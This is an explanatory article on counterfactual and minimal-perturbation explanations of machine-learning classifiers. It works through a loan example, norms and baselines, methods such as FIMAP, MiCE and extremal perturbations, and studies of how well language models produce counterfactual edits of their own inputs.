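# What explanations based on the smallest change to an input reveal about its features, and what they miss

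## What question does a smallest-change explanation answer?

A smallest-change explanation accounts for a single output of a machine-learning model. The analyst looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the output, or the smallest part of the input that is enough to keep the output the same, and presents whatever this search finds as the part that mattered. The method belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. Researchers have applied it to photographs, text and tables of personal data such as loan applications.

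### Classifiers, margins and maps

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Its input consists of features, the units that someone could change or hide, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. It uses the features to compute a score for each class and answers with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the score of that class minus the score of its closest rival. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, use the margin to mark the point where the answer changes. Once the margin falls below zero, a rival class scores higher than the original class.

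The inputs at which the classifier switches answers form the decision boundary. If each possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, the boundary is a surface in that space, and every input lies at some distance from it.

An attribution is a claim about how much each feature matters to one output. *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) describes two common forms, a weighting of the features and a subset of them. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a picture over the input image, usually with the important regions bright. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) informally describes such a map as a summary of where the classifier "looks". An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. But "depends on" can mean several things, and smallest-change methods differ in which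 of them they measure.

### Three questions about one refused loan

Suppose that a bank uses a classifier with two classes, refuse and accept, and three features. An applicant earns £30,000 a year, has two outstanding loans and has missed one payment. The margin in favour of refusal is

26 − income in thousands of pounds + 6 × outstanding loans + 6 × missed payments.

For this applicant it comes to 14, and the bank refuses the loan. (A neural network has no formula short enough to read like this, which is why anyone wants an explanation in the first place.)

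The applicant may want to know what small change would have altered the bank's decision. If their income had been £45,000 and everything else the same, the margin would have been −1 and the bank would have accepted. No smaller rise, in whole thousands of pounds, would have been enough, and neither would any change to the loans alone or to the missed payment alone. The rise in income is therefore a minimal perturbation, which is the smallest change, by a stated measure of size, that alters the output as required. Here, size is the number of features changed.

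A different question is which features must be removed to reverse the refusal. The classifier requires a number in every column, so removing a feature means replacing its value with a baseline value. Here the baseline is a typical applicant with an income of £40,000, one loan and no missed payments. The table gives the margin for every combination of features kept at the applicant's own values, with the rest set to the baseline.

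| Features left as they are | Margin for refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| income, loans, missed payment | 14 | refuse |
| income, loans | 8 | refuse |
| income, missed payment | 8 | refuse |
| loans, missed payment | 4 | refuse |
| income | 2 | refuse |
| loans | −2 | accept |
| missed payment | −2 | accept |
| none | −8 | accept |

If only the income is removed, the margin is 4 and the output is still a refusal. If the income is removed together with either the loans or the missed payment, the output is no longer a refusal. Each of these two pairs is a deletion set, meaning a set of features whose removal changes the output and that contains no smaller set whose removal would also change it.

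We can also ask which features would keep the refusal on their own. Income does, with a margin of 2 when the other two features are at the baseline. It is a sufficient set, meaning a set that preserves the output when all other features are removed, and again no smaller set within it would do so. The loans and the missed payment together form another. That pair is larger than income alone, but it is still minimal because neither feature is enough without the other.

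The same refusal now has three correct explanations, "£15,000 more income", "income and loans" and "income alone". Someone who saw only the highlighted features, and not the question each explanation answers, could easily mistake them for conflicting accounts of the model.

Deletion sets and sufficient sets differ here because the refusal has two separate grounds, either of which is enough to preserve it. A sufficient set needs only one of them, while a deletion set must break both. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same situation in a photograph of two dogs that a classifier labels "dog". The smallest region that preserves the label may cover only one dog, but losing the label requires altering both. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states how the two kinds of set are related: changing a set of features can flip the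 prediction exactly when the features outside the set are not sufficient for it. The rule also applies to removing features, as long as the baseline stays the same. For example, removing income and loans loses the refusal because the missed payment alone is not sufficient for it.

The literature has no settled names for these explanations. Dabkowski and Gal write of a "smallest destroying region" and a "smallest sufficient region". In work that treats the model as a set of logical formulas, a sufficient set of features is called an abductive explanation, and a minimal set whose change can flip the answer is called a contrastive explanation. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, match abductive explanations to the question "Why did I get the loan?" and contrastive ones to "Why didn't I get the loan?" *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*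 (2026) makes a similar distinction between "why this prediction?" and "what would have to change?"

### Closest worlds and adversarial examples

The question of what would have had to change is older than machine learning. Philosophers study it through counterfactuals, which are roughly statements about what would have happened if things had been different. David Lewis began his 1973 book on them with the example "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". *Counterfactuals and Explanation* (Kment 2006) describes his account, on which the statement is true if kangaroos topple over in all the possible worlds without kangaroo tails that are closest, meaning most similar, to the actual one. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Robert Stalnaker developed a related account at about the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019)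 describes this family of views as arguably the most popular in philosophy, though it still has rivals.

Whether such a claim is true then depends on what makes one world more similar to ours than another, and first impressions of similarity are unreliable. Kment discusses the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear catastrophe. A world in which he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than one devastated by nuclear war. If the world where the signal fails were the closest, the claim would be false, but most people think it is true. Lewis responded by ranking the respects in which worlds can resemble each other, with large violations of the laws of nature counting most heavily against closeness. He also accepted that the standard of similarity changes with context.

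Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions. In their opening example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A counterfactual explanation has two parts: the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another if those values had been different and all other variables the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible. An alternative input replaces Lewis's alternative world, and the same trained model determines the outcome.

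The claim is only about the model. Someone who really earned £45,000 might also have fewer debts, but the explanation holds the debts fixed and requires no knowledge of how income and debt affect each other in life. Wachter and colleagues saw this limited scope as an advantage, because people could understand a decision, contest it or work towards a better one without learning how the model computes. They wrote with European data protection law in mind. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union came close to the same idea when it ruled on an automated credit assessment and held that it could be appropriate to inform people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

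The other source is research on how models fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that the model gives a wrong answer. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) traces this work to the study of software reliability. It credits early papers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, with developing methods for making such inputs and trying to explain why they exist. One well-known case is a 3-D printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle.

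An explanation for a loan applicant and an attack on an image classifier can be the same mathematical object. In Freiesleben's definition, a counterfactual to an input x is an input that is as close to x as possible while receiving a different answer. An attacker who wants the least noticeable alteration, and measures distance in the same way, is looking for the same point. The definition does not depend on why someone is searching or whether a person could see the change. Wachter and colleagues wrote that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, later worked out conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent.

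Researchers agree less on what, if anything, still separates these explanations from adversarial attacks. Wachter and colleagues pointed to the measure of distance, since attacks tend to spread tiny changes over many variables while a useful explanation alters few. They also suspected that altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and so don't describe a possible world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people. An applicant understands "income" but learns almost nothing from the brightness of one pixel among thousands.

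Freiesleben objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 redrawn just far enough to be a 9, but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben also imagines an applicant who gets a loan by falsely declaring two more pets. The model processes the extra pets like any other change in input values, such as a higher salary. The change counts as a deception because the applicant's real circumstances, and therefore the right decision, have not changed.

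This argument shows that the two concepts differ. It does not help with a particular altered input, because whether the new answer is wrong depends on the true label, which the model does not contain. A minimal perturbation therefore locates the decision boundary near one input, but it does not show whether the change that reaches the boundary is a reason a person would recognise.

### Norm, mask and baseline

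The analyst of a classifier has to choose a norm, a rule that turns a change into a single number for its size, much as Lewis had to rank similarities between worlds. L0 counts the features that change. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature.

The choice of distance measure can determine which explanation is produced. The refusal can be reversed by the rise in income or by a clean record, since an applicant with no outstanding loans and no missed payment has a margin of −4 even at £30,000. By L0 the rise in income is the smaller change, because it alters one feature and the clean record alters two. By L1, with income in thousands, the clean record is smaller, at 3 compared with 15 for the rise. Recording income in tens of thousands reduces the rise to 1.5 and makes it the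 smaller change again, although nothing about the bank or the applicant is different. To reduce the effect of units, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by a measure of how widely that feature varies across the data, then adding the results. They consider this a sensible first choice for analysts to refine, and note that philosophers have long debated the distance between possible worlds without reaching a consensus.

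To ask about removing and keeping features, the analyst needs a mask, a list of numbers from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each feature to keep. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give every pixel such a number. When the replacement is a plain colour, 1 leaves the pixel as it was, 0 replaces it completely, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. On the loan form, a value of 0.5 for income would mean £35,000, halfway between the applicant's income and the baseline. Each row of the table above corresponds to a mask of zeros and ones. The analyst decides whether to allow values in between, and whether each number applies to a single pixel or a whole patch.

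The analyst also chooses the baseline, and both kinds of region depend on it. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) notes that one needs reference values to put inside the region one deletes, or around the region one keeps. Fong and Vedaldi consider an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of removing evidence also introduces some. If part of a photograph is painted green, the classifier may treat the patch as grass, which can raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. In the loan example, if the typical applicant earned £50,000 instead of £40,000, removing the income alone would be enough to reverse the refusal, so the deletion sets would be different for the same model and the same person. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that an explanation's meaning depends in large part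 on what it means to vary the input.

A stricter definition of sufficiency uses no baseline. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), like the work of Ignatiev and colleagues, counts a set of features as sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. By this definition, income no longer suffices for the refusal, because an applicant earning £30,000 with no loans and no missed payments would be approved.

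## How does the smallest change of values become a set of importance scores?

A smallest-change method that alters the values of features works in two steps. It searches for a nearby input that produces a different output, then turns the difference between the two inputs into a score for each feature. Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a quantity to minimise:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

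In this formula, x is the original input, x′ is a candidate replacement, f(x′) is the model's output for that candidate, and y′ is the target output, which the analyst chooses. The first term measures how far f(x′) is from y′. The second term measures the size of the change from x to x′, using a norm the analyst chooses. λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how heavily missing the target counts relative to making a large change. The model stays fixed, and only x′ varies.

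If λ is small, the lowest total may come from barely changing the input and missing the target. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to the target. They also start from several random inputs, because a search that moves by small improvements can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They keep the best result and suggest the others could serve as additional explanations.

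Subtracting the original input from the changed one shows how much each feature changed, and the sizes of these changes become the importance scores. For images, Elliott and colleagues average the squared change over each pixel's colour channels, then blur the result to produce a saliency map. (Their search also penalises changes inside the network.) Squaring removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a pixel became brighter or darker. In the loan example, the same step would reduce "£15,000 more income" to "income".

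### One model, three maps

Suppose a model with three features, a, b and c, computes the score 4a + 3b + 0c and changes its answer when the score reaches zero. An input with a = 0.5 and b = 1 has a score of 5, whatever the value of c. The smallest change that brings the score to zero depends on the norm used to measure it.

| Norm | Change in a | Change in b | Change in c | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
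| L2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | a matters somewhat more than b |
| L1 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 | only a matters |
| L-infinity | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | a and b matter equally |

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a general formula for the smallest L2 change: each weight times the score, divided by the sum of the squared weights, with the sign reversed. Here the score is 5 and the squared weights add up to 25, so each weight is multiplied by −5/25. With a target of zero and squared L2 distance, the Wachter objective approaches the same answer as λ grows. Its best candidate has a score of 0.19 when λ is 1 and 0.02 when λ is 10.

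Lowering a by one unit lowers the score by 4, and lowering b by one unit lowers it by 3, so under L1 the smallest change alters a alone. L2 squares the changes before adding them, so one large change counts for more than two moderate ones, and the smallest change alters both features in proportion to their weights. Under L-infinity, once a has moved by 0.71, moving b by the same amount adds nothing to the size. L0 doesn't single out one change, because lowering a by 1.25 and lowering b by 1.67 both work and each alters one feature.

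Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one white student with a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction, they searched for the smallest change that would lower the prediction to the average. With plain L2 distance, the grade average fell to −1.6, which is impossible, while the exam score hardly moved. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the grade average fell only to 3.5 and the exam score fell to 33.1. With a scaled L1 distance, the exam score fell to 32.4 and the grade average did not change. A map of the changes would therefore make the grade average look decisive, minor or irrelevant, depending on the distance used.

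### Why the map resembles a gradient

A model's gradient at an input is the list of rates at which the output changes with each feature. For the linear model above, the gradient is the weights, (4, 3, 0). The smallest L2 change, (−0.8, −0.6, 0), is the gradient multiplied by −0.2. The gradient determines how large the change to each feature is relative to the others, and the current score affects only the length of the overall change.

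Much of this carries over to neural networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network follows a linear formula with its own weights in each one. Elliott and colleagues point out that if the original input and the nearest input with a different answer lie in the same region, the L2 change between them points in the direction of steepest descent. A step directly against the gradient lowers the margin more than any other step of the same length, so it brings the margin to zero over the shortest distance.

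If the boundary lies in another region, the weights change along the way. DeepFool handles this by treating the network as linear at the current point, moving to where that approximation reaches zero, and repeating until the answer changes. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it produced very small ones in practice. With more than two classes, it moves toward whichever boundary seems closest. That may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class, because a lower-scoring class may gain on the top score faster as the input changes. Elliott and colleagues describe L2 perturbations as a slightly more robust way of estimating the gradient, since they take some of the network's nonlinearity into account.

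Because the map resembles a gradient, it can fail to show how the score arose. A second input to the linear model, with a = 1.25 and b = 0, also scores 5. Its smallest changes are exactly those in the table, so its maps are identical to the first input's under all three norms. Yet all 5 points come from a in the second input, while in the first, only 2 come from a and 3 come from b. Even though b contributed more to the first input's score, the L2 map ranks a higher and the L1 map leaves b out.

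Fong and Vedaldi make this objection to gradient maps in general. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every image, so they argue that the gradient cannot show what is salient in any one of them. They think non-linear networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. For the linear case, they multiply each weight by the feature's value, which gives (2, 3, 0) for the first input and (5, 0, 0) for the second. Each number is how much the classifier's score would drop if that feature were set to zero. These importance scores distinguish the two inputs, but only by treating zero as the baseline.

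Limits on the permitted values can also distinguish the two inputs. If no feature may fall below zero, the only way to bring the second input's score to zero is to lower a by 1.25, while the first input requires lowering a by 0.5 and b by 1. Such limits have less effect when the change is too small to reach them.

### FIMAP and the claim that what flips an answer produced it

Chapman-Rounds and colleagues designed FIMAP, short for "feature importance by minimal adversarial perturbation", to turn the smallest change into an importance score for any kind of model, even one with no usable gradient. They tested it mainly on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

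The analyst first trains a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the original model's answers and does have a gradient. The analyst then freezes the surrogate and trains a second network, which takes an input and produces a perturbation, a number to add to each feature. Training penalises this second network when the surrogate fails to give the opposite answer to the perturbed input, and also for the squared L2 size of the perturbation. Once trained, the second network can produce a perturbation for a new input in a single pass. Reversing the perturbation's signs gives the importance scores, which are positive for features whose increase would support the current answer.

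This is much faster than running a new search for each input. The training keeps perturbations small across the whole dataset, but it does not guarantee that any particular one is the smallest possible. A perturbation that changes the surrogate's answer may also fail to change the original model's.

Categories need separate treatment because a feature such as marital status cannot rise by 0.3. For each categorical feature, the second network produces a probability for every possible value, and FIMAP draws one of them. An ordinary random draw would block the gradient that training relies on, so FIMAP uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. Changing a category adds a fixed penalty, and the analyst must decide how to weight it against the penalty for changing a number. On census data, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues set the weights to 2.0 for categories and 0.1 for numbers, because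 otherwise the method changed too many categories to be informative. The importance of race relative to age in such a map partly reflects these weights.

The paper compared FIMAP with LIME, a widely used method that runs the model on many altered copies of an input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and reports its weights as importance scores. The data were points in two interlocking crescents, described by two features. Over 2,000 points, the average cosine similarity between the two methods' explanations was 0.936, where 1 means the two lists of scores point in the same direction. It rose to 0.964 without the 10% of points that had the smallest perturbations, which lay close to the decision boundary. LIME took 214 seconds, while FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and then about 0.013 seconds to explain all 2,000 points. FIMAP was therefore four times faster with training included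 and roughly 16,000 times faster once trained, which is less than the five orders of magnitude the paper claims.

The agreement with LIME shows that FIMAP can recover a model's local slope in a simple case, but it gives little evidence about whether the slope is the right thing to measure. Both methods would give b the same weight in the two linear inputs above, so they would agree and still miss the difference between those inputs.

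Chapman-Rounds and colleagues make the stronger claim that features which contribute substantially to the smallest perturbation must also have contributed substantially to the original classification. The input with a = 1.25 and b = 0 is a counterexample if "contributed" means adding to the score relative to zero, because the smallest L2 change lowers b even though b added nothing to the score. The claim holds if "contributed" means only that the answer is sensitive to the feature near this input.

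Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also trained a random forest to tell handwritten 8s from 3s, and their result supports the second meaning. To turn a 3 into an 8, FIMAP partly filled the gaps on the left side of the digit. The pixels there were blank, so they contributed nothing relative to a blank baseline, but the missing strokes are a good reason to call the digit a 3 and not an 8. A method that scores only what is present could not show this.

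The census examples are less convincing. The forest predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For one Black man predicted to earn less than that, the perturbation changed his race to white and the prediction flipped. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing his race was sufficient. But the same perturbation also raised his age from 36 to 40.5 and his weekly hours from 40 to 42.7, so the example does not show that race alone would have been enough. In another case, the perturbation changed a woman's sex to male, added almost eight years to her age and cut her years of education from 9 to 5, and her predicted income rose above the threshold. It would be strange to conclude that her education had been holding her income down. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suspect that the model's boundary reflects correlations between the features, and say that finding the exact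 mechanism would take further work.

One way to separate the features is to test each one individually. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a feature's value is by letting only that feature vary and counting how often the answer can still be changed. To measure sufficiency, it holds the feature fixed, lets all the others vary and checks how far this prevents the answer from changing. The two tests can give different results. In the loan example, changing income alone can reverse the refusal, but holding income fixed does not prevent a reversal.

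A feature's absence from the smallest change also doesn't show that the feature didn't matter. In the law school example, the explanations for Black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network produced both sets of predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is not evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

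A model can also rely on a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with two measurements. The first contains a signal mixed with noise, and the second contains only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the weights are 1 and −1. The smallest L2 change, given by the DeepFool formula, moves both measurements by the same amount. A map of this change is faithful, since the model does use the second measurement. But that measurement is statistically unrelated to the signal, so the map would mislead someone who took it to show which measurements carry the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing such a variable even though doing so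 would have no effect on the real outcome.

### The smallest edit to a text

Words have no numeric values for a search to adjust, and replacing them at random usually produces nonsense. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses a second language model, the editor, to propose changes that read naturally. The editor first learns to fill gaps in a text, given the label that the finished text should have. The gaps replace the words with the largest gradients, which are the words the classifier's output is most sensitive to.

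To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out a share of the words, again chosen by gradient, and gives the editor the text together with the opposing label. The editor writes 15 versions, and the classifier scores each one. MiCE uses binary search between 0% and 55% to search for the smallest share that still changes the classifier's answer. If no version changes it, MiCE keeps the three most promising and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

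The edits changed the classifier's answer for all the film reviews in the test, 99.2% of newsgroup posts and 91.5% of reading-comprehension questions. On average they altered 17%, 26% and 33% of the words respectively. These figures depend on the editor as well as the classifier. When Ross and colleagues skipped the editor's training, the average edit to a film review grew to 36% of the words with the same classifier. The size of an edit is therefore only an upper limit on how far the text lies from the decision boundary. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the answer.

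They also compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had rewritten 76 reviews to reverse their meaning. MiCE changed 18% of the words and people changed 15%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This low overlap is not necessarily a fault, because the people were trying to change the review's meaning, while MiCE searched for any edit that would change the classifier's answer.

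In one enthusiastic review, MiCE changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 and left all the praise in place, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that altered at most 5% of a review, and found that numerical ratings were among the words replaced most often relative to their frequency. They suggest that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. The edits show that a change of rating can outweigh the praise, but showing that the praise had no influence would require changing it while keeping the rating fixed.

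### Asking a language model for its own smallest edit

A large language model can also answer a question and then propose the edit that would have changed its answer. This requires no gradients or separate editor, but the model usually proposes the edit without testing it. Researchers therefore give the edited text to the model in a new conversation and count the edit as valid if the answer changes as intended.

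Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six datasets. When they simply asked for a revised input, validity ranged from 42% to 99% on short sentences from film reviews, but was at most 13% on school mathematics problems, where the edit had to produce a specific new number. In a second prompt, they asked the models to name the parts of the input behind their answer and then alter only those. With this prompt, one Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to above 70%, while the other six models stayed at 10% or below. In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

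Leaving the original exchange in view raised the same Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems from 0% to 86% with the simple prompt, although the revised problems were the same. The test should therefore use a new conversation, because leaving the requested answer visible can make the explanations look far better than they are.

None of this shows whether a valid edit is also the smallest. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three tables that had only two to four features each. One table listed all 1,920 permitted combinations of age and education, and the model had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other two concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers collected the model's answer for every combination, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each one.

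The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. When the models were asked only for a counterfactual, 97% of their edits on the income data were valid, but most were much too large. Across all three tables, only 2.9% matched a smallest possible change. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough to pass the price threshold, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, which changes the prediction but reveals almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

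When asked explicitly for the smallest edit, the models made the opposite error. Their changes were so small that average validity across the seven models fell to 36% on the income data. Exact matches rose to 14.9% across the tables, and no model exceeded 32% on any table. The pattern persisted when Mayne and colleagues tested one model with three other measures of distance and with 20 rewordings of each prompt.

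Arithmetic errors do not fully explain the models' failure. In a separate test, o3 always identified which of four inputs was closest to the original. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model and found that it calculated distances correctly but did not try to predict its own answer to the edited input. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

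Larger models are better at editing ordinary text so that their own answers change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. With the basic prompt, validity (the share of edits that changed the model's answer) on the reviews rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 94% for the largest Qwen model. Each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

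Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the passages people had marked as important, but validity fell from 94% to 83%. The largest Llama model's validity on the same task instead rose from 82% to 89%. They conclude that such prompts can make explanations look more human without making them more faithful.

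The researchers measured the size of an edit by how much of the original text survived. They did not know the smallest edit that would have worked, because nobody can list every possible version of a film review. The results show that large models can often find an edit that changes their own answer. They don't show whether those models still overshoot the boundary, as they did on the small tables. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what newer models can do.

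## How is the smallest region to delete or keep found?

A search for the smallest region to delete or keep adjusts a mask, while the baseline sets the replacement values. The loan form had only eight possible masks of zeros and ones, so a table could list them all. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has too many masks to try them all. It has 50,176 pixels, so the number of possible masks has about 15,000 digits. Some methods allow mask values between 0 and 1 so that a gradient can guide the search. Others test a small selection of masks, and a few use automated proof to cover enormous numbers of inputs at once.

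### Deleting and preserving by gradient

Fong and Vedaldi call the search for a region to delete the "deletion game". It minimises

λ × ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

In this formula, x₀ is the original image, m is the mask and Φ(x₀; m) is the image after masking. The last term, f_c, is the probability that the network gives to class c, usually the class it chose for the original image. The term ‖1 − m‖₁ adds up how much of each pixel the mask removes. λ is the price of removing more, so a larger λ favours a smaller region. (In Wachter and colleagues' formula, λ had the opposite role and multiplied the penalty for missing the target.)

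The matching "preservation game" puts a price on what the mask keeps and rewards a high probability:

λ × ‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The deletion search starts with the smallest disc in the middle of the image that achieves 99% of the score drop from blurring the whole image. It then uses the gradient to adjust all the mask values slightly so that the total falls, and repeats this step 300 times. Because each step recomputes the gradient at the current mask, the result can reflect the joint effect of hiding several regions, which a single gradient at the original image cannot show.

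The baseline determines what a partly removed pixel looks like. If the baseline is an average colour or random noise, the mask value sets how much of it is mixed with the original pixel. For blur, which Fong and Vedaldi use by default, the mask value sets how wide the blur is at that pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

### Swirls on the rim of a cup

GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, recognised a photograph of a cup with high confidence. Fong and Vedaldi ran a search that combined all three baselines and lowered the scores of the network's top five classes. The resulting mask consisted of fine, highly structured swirls along the rim and did not cover the cup, but the network no longer recognised the object. In another photograph, with an average colour as the baseline, the mask left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky.

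In both cases the search had found something close to an adversarial example. A mask with a separate value for every pixel can create new patterns at the edges between kept and removed pixels, and some of these patterns disrupt the network. Constant colours and noise make this easier than blur does because they allow sharp contrasts. Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge that the swirls reveal something true about the network, but they wanted to describe its behaviour on ordinary images.

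They added three restrictions to suppress such patterns:

- **A low-resolution mask.** The search adjusts a grid of 28 by 28 values, 784 in all, then enlarges it eightfold and smooths it. A grid this coarse cannot draw fine swirls.
- **Jitter.** At each step, the image shifts by a random distance of up to three pixels. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with an edge in the photograph loses its advantage.
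- **A total-variation penalty.** This adds a cost for differences between neighbouring mask values, which Fong and Vedaldi cube. A jump from 0 to 1 in a single step costs 1, while the same change spread over ten equal steps costs only 0.01, so the search favours regions with gradual edges.

The finished masks were smoothed further, reduced to plain shapes and applied to 5,000 images to check that the regions did not depend on fine detail. The shapes lowered the score quickly with all three baselines, although the search had used only blur. Anyone can also test a region by editing the photograph. In a picture of a truck, blurring a box based on the mask greatly reduced the score for "truck". Blurring the rear bumper, which another saliency method had highlighted, raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

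Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the method gave poor maps for very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on the mask's size and roughness. The same penalties would hide scattered pixels even if the network relied on them, so when a mask forms one neat patch, its neatness comes partly from the method.

### Fixing the area first

The restricted search adds up three quantities with no common unit: the network's score, the size of the region and its roughness. Choosing weights to balance them can be awkward, as the loan example shows. With the margin as the score, removing the income lowers it by 10, and removing either the loans or the missed payment lowers it by 6. The deletion game removes a feature only if the drop exceeds λ. If λ is 8, it removes only the income, and the refusal stands with a margin of 4. If λ is 5, it removes all three features, one more than necessary. Except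 for a tie at exactly 6, no value of λ selects either of the two deletion sets.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), Fong, Vedaldi and Mandela Patrick fix the area of the region, say at 10% of the image, and search for the mask of that area with the greatest effect on the score, instead of balancing area against effect. Repeating the search for a range of areas gives the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen target. In the loan example, removing the best single feature still leaves a margin of 4, but removing the best pair brings it to −2, so the search stops at two features and returns that pair as a deletion set.

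To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalises any difference from a target list of zeros and ones. For a ten-pixel image and an area of 30%, the target is seven zeros followed by three ones. The penalty still has a weight, but the analyst makes it very large, so its exact value has little influence on the mask.

The method also no longer needs a penalty to keep the mask smooth. It builds each mask from overlapping soft-edged discs and gives each pixel roughly the highest value of any disc there. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi prove that, with an exact maximum, the mask cannot change more steeply than the edge of a single disc, so it cannot pick out an isolated pixel.

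Their main experiments use the preservation version, with the score on the unaltered photograph as the target. They call the resulting mask extremal, meaning that no smaller mask reaches the target. This holds only among smooth masks of the areas they tried, and only if the search found the best mask for each area. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that it did, so the mask's area is best read as an upper limit on the smallest area that reaches the target.

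The sweep also shows the order in which parts of an object become useful. Small masks kept a banjo's fretboard or an elephant's tusk, and larger ones took in more of the object. If a larger area only adds evidence for the class, the best larger mask should score at least as high as the best smaller one. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi tested this on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For areas up to the one that reached the target, it held for 98.45% of the images. In the remaining cases, either the extra region lowered the class's score or the search missed a better mask.

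### Restricting the mask to one outline

Smooth masks can still break into several pieces. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by searching for an outline instead of a value for each pixel. The outline has a centre and a radius that varies with direction, like a circle with waves added. It takes two numbers to describe the centre, one for the average radius and two for each wave, for a total of 13 with the five waves used in most of the experiments.

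The region is always a single piece without holes, and a straight line from the centre to any point in it stays inside. This constraint leaves little room for adversarial patterns, but it also excludes many real shapes. Karimzadeh and colleagues say the method captures long, thin objects poorly, cannot follow deep hollows, and may include irrelevant pixels in a region. Several outlines can cover several objects, though the paper shows one case where four outlines failed to.

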